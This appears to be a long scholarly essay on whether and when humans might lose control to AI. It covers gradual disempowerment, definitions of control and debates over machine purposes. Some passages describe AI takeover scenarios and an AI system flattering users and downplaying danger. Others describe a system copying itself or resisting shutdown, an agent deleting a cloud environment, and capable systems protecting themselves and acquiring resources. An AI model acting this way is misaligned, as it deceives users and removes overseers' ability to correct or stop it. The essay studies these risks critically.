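Many critics doubt that humans would lose power to machines at all. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen wonders whether humans were ever in control, and expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human owners. He points out that any individual would be almost helpless if the rest of society united against them, but this hardly ever happens because people don't collude well enough. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude any better.

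Mowshowitz correctly replies that the argument doesn't involve collusion. Rent can become unaffordable for a tenant without landlords conspiring, if other people will pay more. He also doubts that ownership would mean control, because competition would push owners to let AI systems run their firms, as in *The Silent Consensus*. This seems plausible for daily management, but an owner who never interferes can still sell the firm or spend its profits.

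In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson agrees that humans would stop earning wages. But he argues that if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, humans could tax them at more than 50 per cent. Humans could also have AI systems invest for them, which would undermine the earlier illustration, because it gives no reason why people's wealth should grow more slowly than the firms'. People with money can also influence culture by choosing what to consume, even if AI systems produce nearly all of it.

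Davidson expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to gain enormous power. He can't see why they would lose it to machines unless the machines were misaligned. There would be only a few dozen such people, with truthful superintelligent advisers to warn them and strong reasons to agree on limits. He guesses that all humans losing power, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If power did become that concentrated, most people would still lose it, but mainly to other humans.

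Defenders of the gradual account can reply that formal power often gives its holder very little control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses kings as an example in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He also mentions the English aristocrats who owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution and missed out on most of the new wealth, even though they could see what was happening.

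Neither example fits very well. The aristocrats lost their position to other people, and English kings did not drift into a ceremonial role. Parliament's supporters executed one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688. Duvenaud himself says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep a small share of the machine economy forever. He worries that they would be useless heads of an enormous economy they didn't understand, and would depend on others to keep respecting their property. Property rights need a government to enforce them, so keeping that share would also depend on the state.

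Duvenaud doesn't expect voters to protect themselves. Politicians would promise to save jobs, he says, but competition with other countries would leave them no practical way to do it. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments would find the protests intolerable and restrict them. Wiblin sees a tension in people losing political power just as they become better able to make trouble. Duvenaud accepts this and says that their ability to make trouble would provoke the crackdown. He may be right about some governments, but one that still faced elections would probably try paying the unemployed before repressing them.

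Davidson also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. But he describes a scenario in which they might not do so. About twenty companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger. People who worry about this use less AI and so become poorer and less influential than others. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. It still requires somewhat misaligned AI systems, since they don't tell people the truth about where things are heading.

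Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not everyone is dead. The estimate is his personal opinion, not a result of the paper, and he calls himself an amateur in the relevant social sciences. It covers both sudden takeovers and gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment and ends with a failure of alignment or a faster takeover. He says his estimate would be only 5 or 10 per cent if he counted a future of flourishing, competing machines as a good one.

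### Where is the resistance?

The most detailed criticism from the social sciences comes from Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. of describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Part of the problem, he says, is that every feedback loop in their accounts makes matters worse, while real societies also have loops that counteract change. If unemployment rises, for instance, angry voters may demand limits on AI, which slow its adoption and so reduce unemployment.

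This criticism is slightly unfair to both accounts. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such corrections at length and argue that they can backfire. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more surveillance, and the blackouts cause riots. So people do react in these scenarios, but their reactions never help. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly gives political instability after mass unemployment as an example of a further harm. Jedlička is right that unrest could also stop the process.

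Jedlička gives several examples of people resisting new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks AI could meet stronger resistance than earlier machines did, because many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who know how to organise. He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

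Private life might create similar divisions. Jedlička cites an experiment in which young children grew attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and took comfort from them while their mothers were away. People who grow up with machines like these may defend them politically. Others may resent machines that seem to limit their freedom, and psychologists have long observed that people try to regain freedoms they feel they are losing. A child's attachment to a robot is weak evidence about political behavior, but it makes it harder to assume that everyone will react to AI in the same way.

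Resistance failed to stop most of the machines in these examples. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and England still came to weave its cloth by machine. History gives good reason to expect people to resist AI, but much weaker reason to expect them to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues would add that the Luddites' employers still needed workers, and that an AI-powered security force could make a revolt much harder. People would therefore have to resist early, while institutions still depended on them.

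Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to cause the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. These differences make disempowerment much less likely to have a single worldwide date, but they may not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

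### Is the gradual account technologically determinist?

Jedlička's broadest charge is technological determinism. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper about information retrieval, the field behind search engines, defines this as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and forces society to adapt. The opposing view is that technology and society shape each other. Jedlička also recognises a weaker form, in which society has some effect on technology but technical momentum matters most. He thinks the gradual scenarios are still determinist because they extend current trends while assuming that people's attitudes will barely change.

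He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Another of his examples is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a fight between railway companies over the width of their tracks. Parliament chose the width, and nothing about steam engines required that choice. But once the tracks were down, changing the width became very expensive. So the example also supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people may make early decisions about AI casually and then find they can't undo them.

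The charge of determinism seems about half right. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes events to competition between firms and between states, not to a logic inherent in machines, and says that people can still intervene. It cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition can constrain the overall result even if each participant is free to choose differently for a while. If competition always won in the end, people would have little more choice than in a truly determinist story. But it doesn't always win, since governments limit it with labour laws, safety standards and treaties.

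### A break caused by expectation

Jedlička's alternative is a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting a technological one. He starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's account of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals will make it fail, even if it was sound. People who expect superintelligence could likewise change the world before anyone builds it, or even if nobody ever does.

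If enough people believe a forecast that AI is about to take control, they may prevent it from coming true by stopping AI's development or forcing it in a different direction. Jedlička counts such a response as a social singularity only if it becomes powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so not every protest or regulatory delay qualifies. By that standard, the July 2026 request by AI company employees for tools to pace development was at most an early sign, because the companies have kept releasing stronger models.

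A social singularity would not necessarily protect people from AI. People might ignore the warnings and build the technology. A government might crush the unrest and come out stronger, which could delay change for decades. Or a revolution might target the AI companies, followed by a counterrevolution against their opponents. Jedlička gives no probabilities and says the timing and character of such a break are hard to predict. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an upheaval interrupted them, and that an AI takeover could happen regardless.

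These concessions are sensible, but they leave the theory compatible with almost anything. Even twenty years without resistance would not rule out a later upheaval. The theory is useful mainly for showing that a smooth decline is only one possible path, and that forecasts of a handover influence what happens because employees, voters and governments read them. A forecast that control will pass to machines in 2030 may provoke a law that prevents it, or persuade people that resistance is pointless.

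### What becomes of the date

If the gradual account is right, humanity may never hand over control on a particular day or to a particular machine. People would lose influence at different times. A translator might lose her bargaining power years before a soldier does, and a large shareholder might keep his after both had lost theirs. Citizens of one country might still be able to change course when citizens of another could not. An average of these dates would have little practical meaning.

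This makes the forecast more realistic but also harder to test. A prediction of a takeover by 2030 can be proved wrong in 2031, but a prediction of slow decline isn't disproved when people still seem to be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues partly address this by proposing measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Duvenaud told Wiblin that one of his co-authors is helping to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. But a falling score would not show whether people could still reverse the decline.

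Some very important decisions along the way would still happen on specific dates. Davidson's reassurance depends on humans owning the capital, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. Both sides therefore have reason to care about when a country first lets an AI system own property in its own right. They also have reason to care about when an army no longer needs soldiers who could refuse an order.

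## What is control, and how much of it do humans have now?

Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can stop a government from doing something terrible, but they can't make it govern well. Whether they have any control over the country depends on what "control" means, and most people who warn about losing it to AI don't define it. Chin and colleagues rightly complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is or exactly what people would lose. Without a definition, a forecaster can call almost any bad outcome a loss of control, and a critic can reply that people never had any.

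### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues propose that someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. "Someone" can be a person, a company, a country or, in principle, an AI system. The goals also can't be a "foregone conclusion", so a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise. A lottery winner doesn't control the lottery, because they couldn't win it reliably.

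Under this definition, control means getting what one wants, whereas people usually think of it as making something else behave. A farmer with complete command of his fields has control in the usual sense, but he may still go hungry because he can't cook.

In this account, being in control takes four things:

- *Goal-setting.* People must be able to choose goals and change them when circumstances change. A parliament too deadlocked to pass any bill fails here, even if its civil service works perfectly.
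- *A working control loop.* People must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and act. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors and the crew lost control of the aircraft.
- *Requisite variety.* People need enough different responses to deal with whatever might knock them off course. In 2014, the Swiss air force operated only in office hours, so it had no response to an incident outside them and had to call on France and Italy.
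- *Aligned subsystems.* The parts of an organisation must not work against its goals. If one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output, both may be good at their jobs, but the company doesn't control its payroll.

The four conditions overlap, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify failures. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, which looks like a lack of variety. But NASA was also under political pressure to launch 24 flights a year, so the goal of launching quickly conflicted with that of launching safely.

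People can meet this definition by wanting less. Samuel Butler imagined humans living comfortably under machines that feed and breed them. Such people might reliably achieve every goal they set, if they no longer set any that the machines would block. Chin and colleagues could reply that these people have lost control at a higher level, because their account places long-term goals and ideals above everyday ones. That reply works for people who still have those ideals, but not for later generations who may never have had them.

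### Twelve disturbances and three responses

The condition about variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to his law of requisite variety (1956), having too few responses limits what anyone can achieve.

Suppose a hospital gives one drug to twelve kinds of patient through a pump with three settings. At any one setting, each kind of patient ends up with a different level of the drug in their blood. However the hospital matches settings to patients, it must use at least one setting for four or more kinds, so there will be at least four different blood levels.

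In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R distinct outcomes. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the division into a subtraction, so about 3.58 bits of disturbance minus 1.58 bits of response leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. The hospital would need at least twelve settings to give every patient the same level.

The calculation holds only if the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome, and if each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. A roof fails the second condition because it keeps a ward equally dry in drizzle, hail and snow. If one response can produce the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum falls to D/(R × k). With k = 4, the minimum for the hospital is one, so three settings might be enough to give everyone the same level.

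The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not their quality. If all four blood levels are safe, the hospital has all the control it needs. Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success either, because the staff can't choose the right one of the twelve settings unless they can tell which kind of patient they are treating.

This law doesn't show that humans could never control a superintelligent system, even if the system could do far more things than they have responses for. An off switch is a single response, but if it works, it produces the same outcome whatever the system was doing. A superintelligent system might prevent people from using the switch, but that needs a separate argument. The law is a better objection to plans in which people correct each of the system's actions individually, though even there people may not need such fine control. Chin and colleagues point out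 that a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep.

People can lack the variety they need because they have fewer responses than before. Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. The assistant answered routine questions quickly, but service in unusual cases became much worse. Klarna's chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. People can also lack variety because they face more disturbances. A court flooded with AI-made fake evidence may be unable to cope even with as many judges as before.

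Keeping subsystems aligned can reduce variety too. A delivery company that dictates every turn its drivers make can be sure that they follow the plan, but not that they will get round a closed road. Similarly, an AI system that can do only what its operators foresaw is easier to keep aligned but less useful when something unforeseen happens.

### Who loses control, and of what?

On this definition, whether people have control depends on which people and which goals we mean. The captain of the *Titanic*, for example, lost control of the ship and then died. Some of the surviving passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but they still reached America, which was presumably what they cared about most. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, nearly everyone might have reached New York without the ship.

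The phrase "humanity loses control" has the same ambiguity, because it doesn't specify which humans lose control. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the American committee keeps control while the Chinese leaders lose it.

People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. In December 2025, according to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment for one of Amazon's cloud services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. People who relied on the service couldn't do what they had planned, but Kiro gained no control over their businesses, so it would be misleading to say that they had handed control to it.

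This makes losing control very ordinary. Chin and colleagues accept this, and give missed trains and lost elections as examples. They are right that a useful account should cover small failures, because these can build into large ones. But if the term covers both a missed train and human extinction, we need some way to tell them apart. Stix and colleagues, whose work they discuss, propose judging a loss of control by its severity and its persistence. The outage was fairly severe for some businesses but lasted less than a day. A critical transition point would have to involve a loss that was extreme on both measures.

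People can often tell how severe a disruption is while it is happening, but not how long it will last. In the first hour of an outage, for example, nobody knows whether it will last thirteen hours or a month.

### Rival definitions

Other definitions focus on the AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. Anthony Aguirre writes about a "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its human controllers.

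These definitions give different answers in fairly simple cases. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set doses. Have the people there lost control?

| Definition | The system copies itself elsewhere, and staff delete the copies a week later | Doctors sign every dose unread, but the doses are right | A fault stops all drug orders for 13 hours | Nobody can switch the system off, but patients get the care they want |
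|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for a week | No, if they can still stop it | No, if they can still stop it | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | No, since there was a way back | No, if they could start checking again | No | Probably |
| Control inversion | No | Arguably | No | Only if it also directs the staff |
| Chin and colleagues | Only of the goal of containing it | Not while the doses stay right | Yes, of that day's treatment | Not if patients can change their goals and still achieve them |

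The last case is the most important for forecasts of a handover. The hospital has lost control under the EU's definition, but under Chin and colleagues' definition the patients may have more control than ever. Much depends on the word "reliably". If nobody can stop the system, patients will get the care they want only as long as the system keeps providing it. Ten good years would be some evidence that it will, but people would have no remedy if it stopped.

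An AI system may actively undermine human control, or people may lose control passively by relying on the system too much. These problems need different remedies. Better security may help with the first, but it won't help when a doctor has stopped reading what she signs. The two can also occur together, since a system might undermine human control by being so agreeable and so rarely wrong that people stop checking it.

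Barrett and colleagues also report the view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in itself. This is plausible for a passenger in a driverless taxi that doesn't stop when asked, even if it arrives safely. It is less plausible as an explanation of why a handover would be so bad, because people who didn't notice they had lost control wouldn't suffer this harm.

### Did humans ever have control?

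The engineer Edward Lee writes in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He asks who "we" are supposed to be, and calls it "patently absurd" to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything.

Lee's main argument is that technology evolves, and engineers merely supply the mutations. For most of his career, he thought of the software he wrote as the product of his own decisions, an attitude he now calls "digital creationism". He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, and a very bad boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so it is really the sea that fashions the boats. Similarly, programmers depend on existing tools and languages, and users determine which products survive. Lee suggests that teenagers may have done more than engineers to shape Facebook, which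 also changed the teenagers.

This is a good argument that designers don't control what becomes of their designs, but a weaker one that humans in general don't. Unlike the sea, which doesn't have preferences about boats, teenagers were choosing what they liked. They had some influence over Facebook, even though none of them chose the result.

Lee also takes back part of his conclusion when he says that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. But a captain who reliably brings a supertanker into port is in control of it, however slowly it turns. Lee is more moderate in his later abstract for *Are We In Control?* (2024), where he says that a chaotic evolutionary process plays a major role in technology and asks the better question of how much control humans have.

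People have also occasionally done what he calls absurd. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually been recovering. This shows that collective control is possible, but it was an unusually easy case because industry could find substitutes for the chemicals, and it would be rash to expect the same success with AI.

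In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the older idea that technology has escaped human direction. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a hospital might buy an expensive scanner to improve its patients' health and end up judging its doctors by how many scans they order. The hospital would be achieving its goals reliably, but the scanner would have changed them. If this happens often, a society can lose control in an important sense without failing at anything it is trying to do.

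Some social theorists reject the notion of control more completely. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means watching how a system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they themselves mean by control, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about the word.

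### The Choice Transition

Another version of the sceptical view is that humans don't control history yet. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) begin by asking which forces best explain what happens in the world. Their answer is physics for ten billion years ago, biological evolution for ten million years ago, and the spread of culture for ten thousand years ago. Unlike these forces, humans can look ahead to what might come next, but so far they are good only at small- and medium-scale steering, such as putting up buildings or running vaccination campaigns.

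The paper gives three reasons why people don't steer history on the largest scale: they don't understand the long-run effects of what they do, they mostly care about the short run, and they find it hard to coordinate. Much of history therefore results from forces that nobody chose. Some of these arise when people pursue smaller aims. Individual preferences for meat have, through markets, produced factory farms that many people find repugnant. Countries that want to be safe get into arms races. Old laws and political institutions also shape history, and although people once chose them, they are now hard to change.

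People have tried to shape the long-term future, for example by framing the US constitution, abolishing slavery and founding the United Nations. Some of these efforts succeeded, but Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D note that all of them had important consequences nobody expected. They also doubt that the modern world is close to what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

The possible change to deliberate steering has been called the Choice Transition. It would happen if some person or group became powerful enough to decide which new forces could emerge, and therefore to stay in charge. They would need to be farsighted, care about the long term, and be able to coordinate. They wouldn't need to be all-powerful, and there could be many of them. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate might qualify, as might an immortal dictator or a coalition of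 AI systems.

AI could make deliberate steering possible by helping people predict and cooperate. For instance, AI negotiators could examine each side's secrets, reach a fair bargain, and then be deleted so that the secrets never leaked. But AI could also make deliberate steering harder if much more efficient AI-run competitors kept companies from pursuing their owners' values.

On this view, the most important event may be that somebody gains control of history for the first time. This is nearly the opposite of most handover forecasts, in which humans have control and then lose it. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D expect the change to be very hard to reverse, but they describe it as a process like the Industrial Revolution rather than "a single crisp moment". People might recognise only in retrospect that it had begun.

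The paper's evidence that humans steer so little is rather soft, because it rests on judgements about what share of a good explanation each force deserves, and that share depends on what needs explaining. Market forces explain why there are factory farms much better than they explain why a particular country banned one kind of cage. The claim that the transition would be permanent is also uncertain. A group that could foresee every threat to its position might keep it forever, but one that only thought it could might be overthrown by a threat it had missed. The paper acknowledges that foresight might never catch up with the growing complexity of the world.

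Still, the basic observation seems right. Nobody decided what the world economy would look like in 2026, and nobody could have. Many governments can influence a large part of it, but none can choose the result.

### Is more control always better?

Forecasts of a handover also tend to treat control as one thing that people have or lack. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) separates several aspects of it: whether a thing follows someone's wishes, and whether that person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. These may belong to different people. For example, perhaps only the vendor understands a hospital's dosing software, while the pharmacists monitor it and the board can cancel the contract. There may then be no single person or group who could hand over all control of the software, and the hospital could lose one part of that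 control and keep the rest.

He adds that control may be direct or indirect, and that it varies in robustness. A passenger controls a taxi indirectly, by telling the driver where to go. A good driver has more robust control than a poor one because she can also control the car in snow or when she is tired. AI systems may be much easier to control in a laboratory than outside it, so a company might have a great deal of control that isn't robust.

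Nyholm mainly argues that control isn't always good. Direct control can be unsafe, as when a self-driving car obeys a passenger who tells it to stop in the middle of a motorway. Control can also be wrong in itself. People admire self-control but condemn someone who tries to control another adult completely. If a robot were a person, or even a convincing representation of one, there would be something bad about wanting complete control over it, but it might be dangerous not to have that control. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma, and his preferred solution is to avoid building humanlike robots unless there is a very strong reason to.

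Chin and colleagues mention Vacek's reply that people should want considerable but not complete control over AI. This seems right. Complete control would defeat the purpose of a system that is supposed to work things out for itself. Considerable control over another person is also often acceptable. A teacher may stop a pupil from cheating, and an employer may insist that the work gets done, although neither may choose the other person's religion. So the fact that slavery is wrong doesn't by itself show that supervising a humanlike robot is wrong.

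The reply makes the dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it. Control over employees and pupils is acceptable in large part because employees can resign and pupils grow up. A robot that nobody could ever release would be in a different position if it could be wronged, though Nyholm doubts that it will ever be possible to wrong a robot.

His question about who is controlling whom is at least as important when all the parties are human. "Keeping humans in control" sounds like self-control, as though humanity were one person, but it could also describe a few officials using obedient AI systems to control everyone else.

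### Can people lose what they only partly have?

Even if Lee is right that people have never had much control over technology, they may still have some to lose. Someone with only £50 in the bank can still have it stolen, and may miss it more than a rich person would.

The same is true of correcting mistakes. Suppose humanity makes ten serious collective mistakes in a century and corrects six of them. That would be a poor record, and it would not amount to controlling history. But if people could correct only two, eight mistakes would go uncorrected instead of four. If one of the extra four were fatal, the modest control they used to have would have been enough to save them.

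People can also benefit from forces they don't control, such as employers' need for workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove such forces. If it does, the sceptics' point that humans have little control now makes the loss more serious, because people who depended on those forces will have little else to fall back on.

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, which Chin and colleagues summarise. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. The claim that people never had control gives almost no reason to dismiss the first two. A prisoner and a farmer who can no longer buy seed have both lost something important, even if neither ever had any say in world history.

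The objection has more force against disenfranchisement, since it isn't clear that anyone determines humanity's future now. But people can determine a result without choosing it. Drivers cause a traffic jam that none of them wants, and there wouldn't be one if enough of them decided to take the train. They have influence over the jam without controlling it, and they would lose that influence if AI systems made all the decisions about when and where to travel.

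The sceptics are right that forecasters often compare the future with an imaginary present. Markets already produce results nobody chose, so a forecast that AI-run markets will do the same does not predict a change. To show a loss of control, a forecaster has to name something that people can do now but won't be able to do later, such as banning a chemical, removing a government or going on strike. People have done all of these things, so it is possible to check whether they still can.

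If Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D are right, people could also lose the chance to gain a kind of control they have never had. Humans might be a few decades away from being able to choose their long-run future together. If an AI system or a small group took charge before then, they would lose that chance, even if they kept as much control as they have today.

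## Does a handover need machines with purposes of their own?

Talk of an AI system taking charge suggests that the system wants something. Critics have argued for more than sixty years that machines want nothing, so people have nobody to hand control to. An early version of this dispute appeared in *Science* in 1960 and was partly about a checkers program.

### Wiener and Samuel

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejects the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Its example is an IBM checkers program that reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave to different features of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play, the program could beat its programmer, who had written its rules but couldn't foresee its moves well enough to win.

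Most of the article's warnings are about speed. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has done it. An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. Another example is a bottle factory that has no wish to ruin anyone. Its owner programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

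Arthur Samuel, who worked for IBM and had written the checkers program, replied that September. The machine has no will, he says in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. His argument seems to be this:

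1. A machine does only what its instructions lead it to do, unless it malfunctions.
2. People write the instructions.
3. So any intention that a machine appears to have is a person's, or derives from a person's.
4. So a machine can't take control away from people.

Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the last. A derived intention may be one the programmer never considered and would have forbidden. Suppose a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system does so by rejecting referrals. The intention to reject them derives from the hospital's instruction, but it can still harm patients.

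Samuel hadn't changed his mind two decades later. In draft comments on a much earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) approvingly quotes Wiener's old view that machines endanger people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He expects computers to take over many more human tasks, but calls Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession". Their views were closer than this suggests. Wiener's 1960 article does compare machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, but the bottle factory is a clear case of danger that comes from human stupidity.

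Others made Samuel's point by comparing computers to tools. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that also interviewed Wiener, a Dr Fano says that a computer, like a knife, may be dangerous in irresponsible hands, and that nobody would ban knives for that reason. But a computer, unlike a knife, can keep operating for months while its owner is elsewhere.

Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* counts Wiener among the prophets whose prophecies didn't come true. That is correct on the largest scale, but the 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital is a smaller counterexample. The firm's faulty trading software made millions of decisions in forty-five minutes and lost $440 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) uses this case to show that software can do great damage without malice. The case also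 fits the point about ataxia, since the firm owned the machines and could have turned them off at any time.

### Searle's argument from consciousness

John Searle, a philosopher of mind, gave the objection a more careful basis in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It rests on his older thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, which tells him what symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position. His argument against a machine takeover then runs:

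1. Computers manipulate symbols according to rules, which isn't enough to produce consciousness.
2. Without consciousness, a thing has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. Computers could set out to destroy people on their own only if they had a real motive.
4. So they won't.

Searle accepts that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine writes that, for Searle, computers are like fires and nuclear reactions, dangerous only when people misuse them. The comparison doesn't support this, because the reactors at Fukushima melted down after a tsunami, though nobody had misused them and they had no motives of their own.

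Many philosophers reject the opening premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's target is functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of the causal role it plays, whether neurons or transistors play it. If functionalism is true, a computer could have real desires. But critics can answer Searle's argument about takeovers without settling this, because the third premise is much easier to attack.

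Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, grants for the sake of argument that computers have no desires and calls what they have "z-desires" (z for zombie). A chess program plays many fast games against itself and adjusts the values it gives to positions. It might come to give a high value to having both rooks on the c-file, although no programmer mentioned this. Searle can say that the program merely z-desires this, but it will still move its rooks there. Searle has also admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A duplicate of a murderer's brain would presumably murder people without any real motive.

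In one passage, Searle says that inner processes matter and external behaviour doesn't. Hibbard (2014) replies in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* that Searle "has this backwards". Searle was writing about how to build an artificial brain, where inner processes do matter, but people who want to avoid being hit by a driverless car should care mostly about where it goes.

### Purposes without a mind

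These replies rely on a functional view of agency, in which a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions by their expected effects on some outcome, and changes those actions as circumstances change so that the outcome still tends to come about. A thermostat barely qualifies because it has only one way to respond, while a chess program easily qualifies because it keeps working toward checkmate whatever its opponent does. The definition doesn't refer to feelings. MIRI points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also leaves open whether the system is conscious.

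In a reply to such critics that MIRI quotes, the AI researcher Stuart Russell says the worry is simply about machines that make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that effectively serve the objective people specified. He adds that if a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values.

Suppose a hospital has 100 staff-hours a day to divide between treating patients and cleaning wards. Staff treat two patients an hour, and the hospital asks a scheduling system to treat as many patients as possible. With *t* hours of treatment and *c* hours of cleaning, the system maximises 2*t* subject to *t* + *c* = 100. The best answer is *t* = 100 and *c* = 0, which means 200 patients treated and no wards cleaned. A manager who worried about infection might have chosen 80 hours of treatment and 20 of cleaning, and treated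 160 patients. The system drops cleaning only because the formula gives it no value. The hospital can add a rule requiring 20 hours of cleaning, but it can add such rules only for things that somebody has thought of.

A manager who read this schedule would reject it, so it could lead to a loss of control only if the system also acted too fast for people to correct it or could stop them from doing so. Like Bostrom, Russell expects a sufficiently capable system to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its task. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, and that human despots owe their ambitions to evolution. MIRI agrees that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, but replies that very different goals can call for the same intermediate steps.

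MIRI also suggests asking how often wild species treat humans as friends rather than as obstacles or food. Like Vinge's comparison with rabbits, this comparison leaves out that people choose which AI systems to keep, much as they chose which dogs to breed.

So the functional view defeats Searle's reason for thinking that people are safe, but it isn't a reason to think they are in danger. A forecaster still has to argue that AI systems will promote outcomes different from what people want, and that people won't correct this in time.

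### Dennett's clueless machines

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued against Searle for decades. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a reliable way to predict what it will do. One might therefore expect him to have feared superintelligence. Instead, Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared it to an urban legend and said that it distracted people from a nearer danger. His argument goes roughly like this:

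1. It is sensible to give a task to a machine once the machine does it more reliably than people do.
2. People tend to credit such machines with more understanding than they have.
3. So people will give the machines authority over things that they aren't competent to decide.
4. Meanwhile, people will lose the skills they would need if the machines failed.

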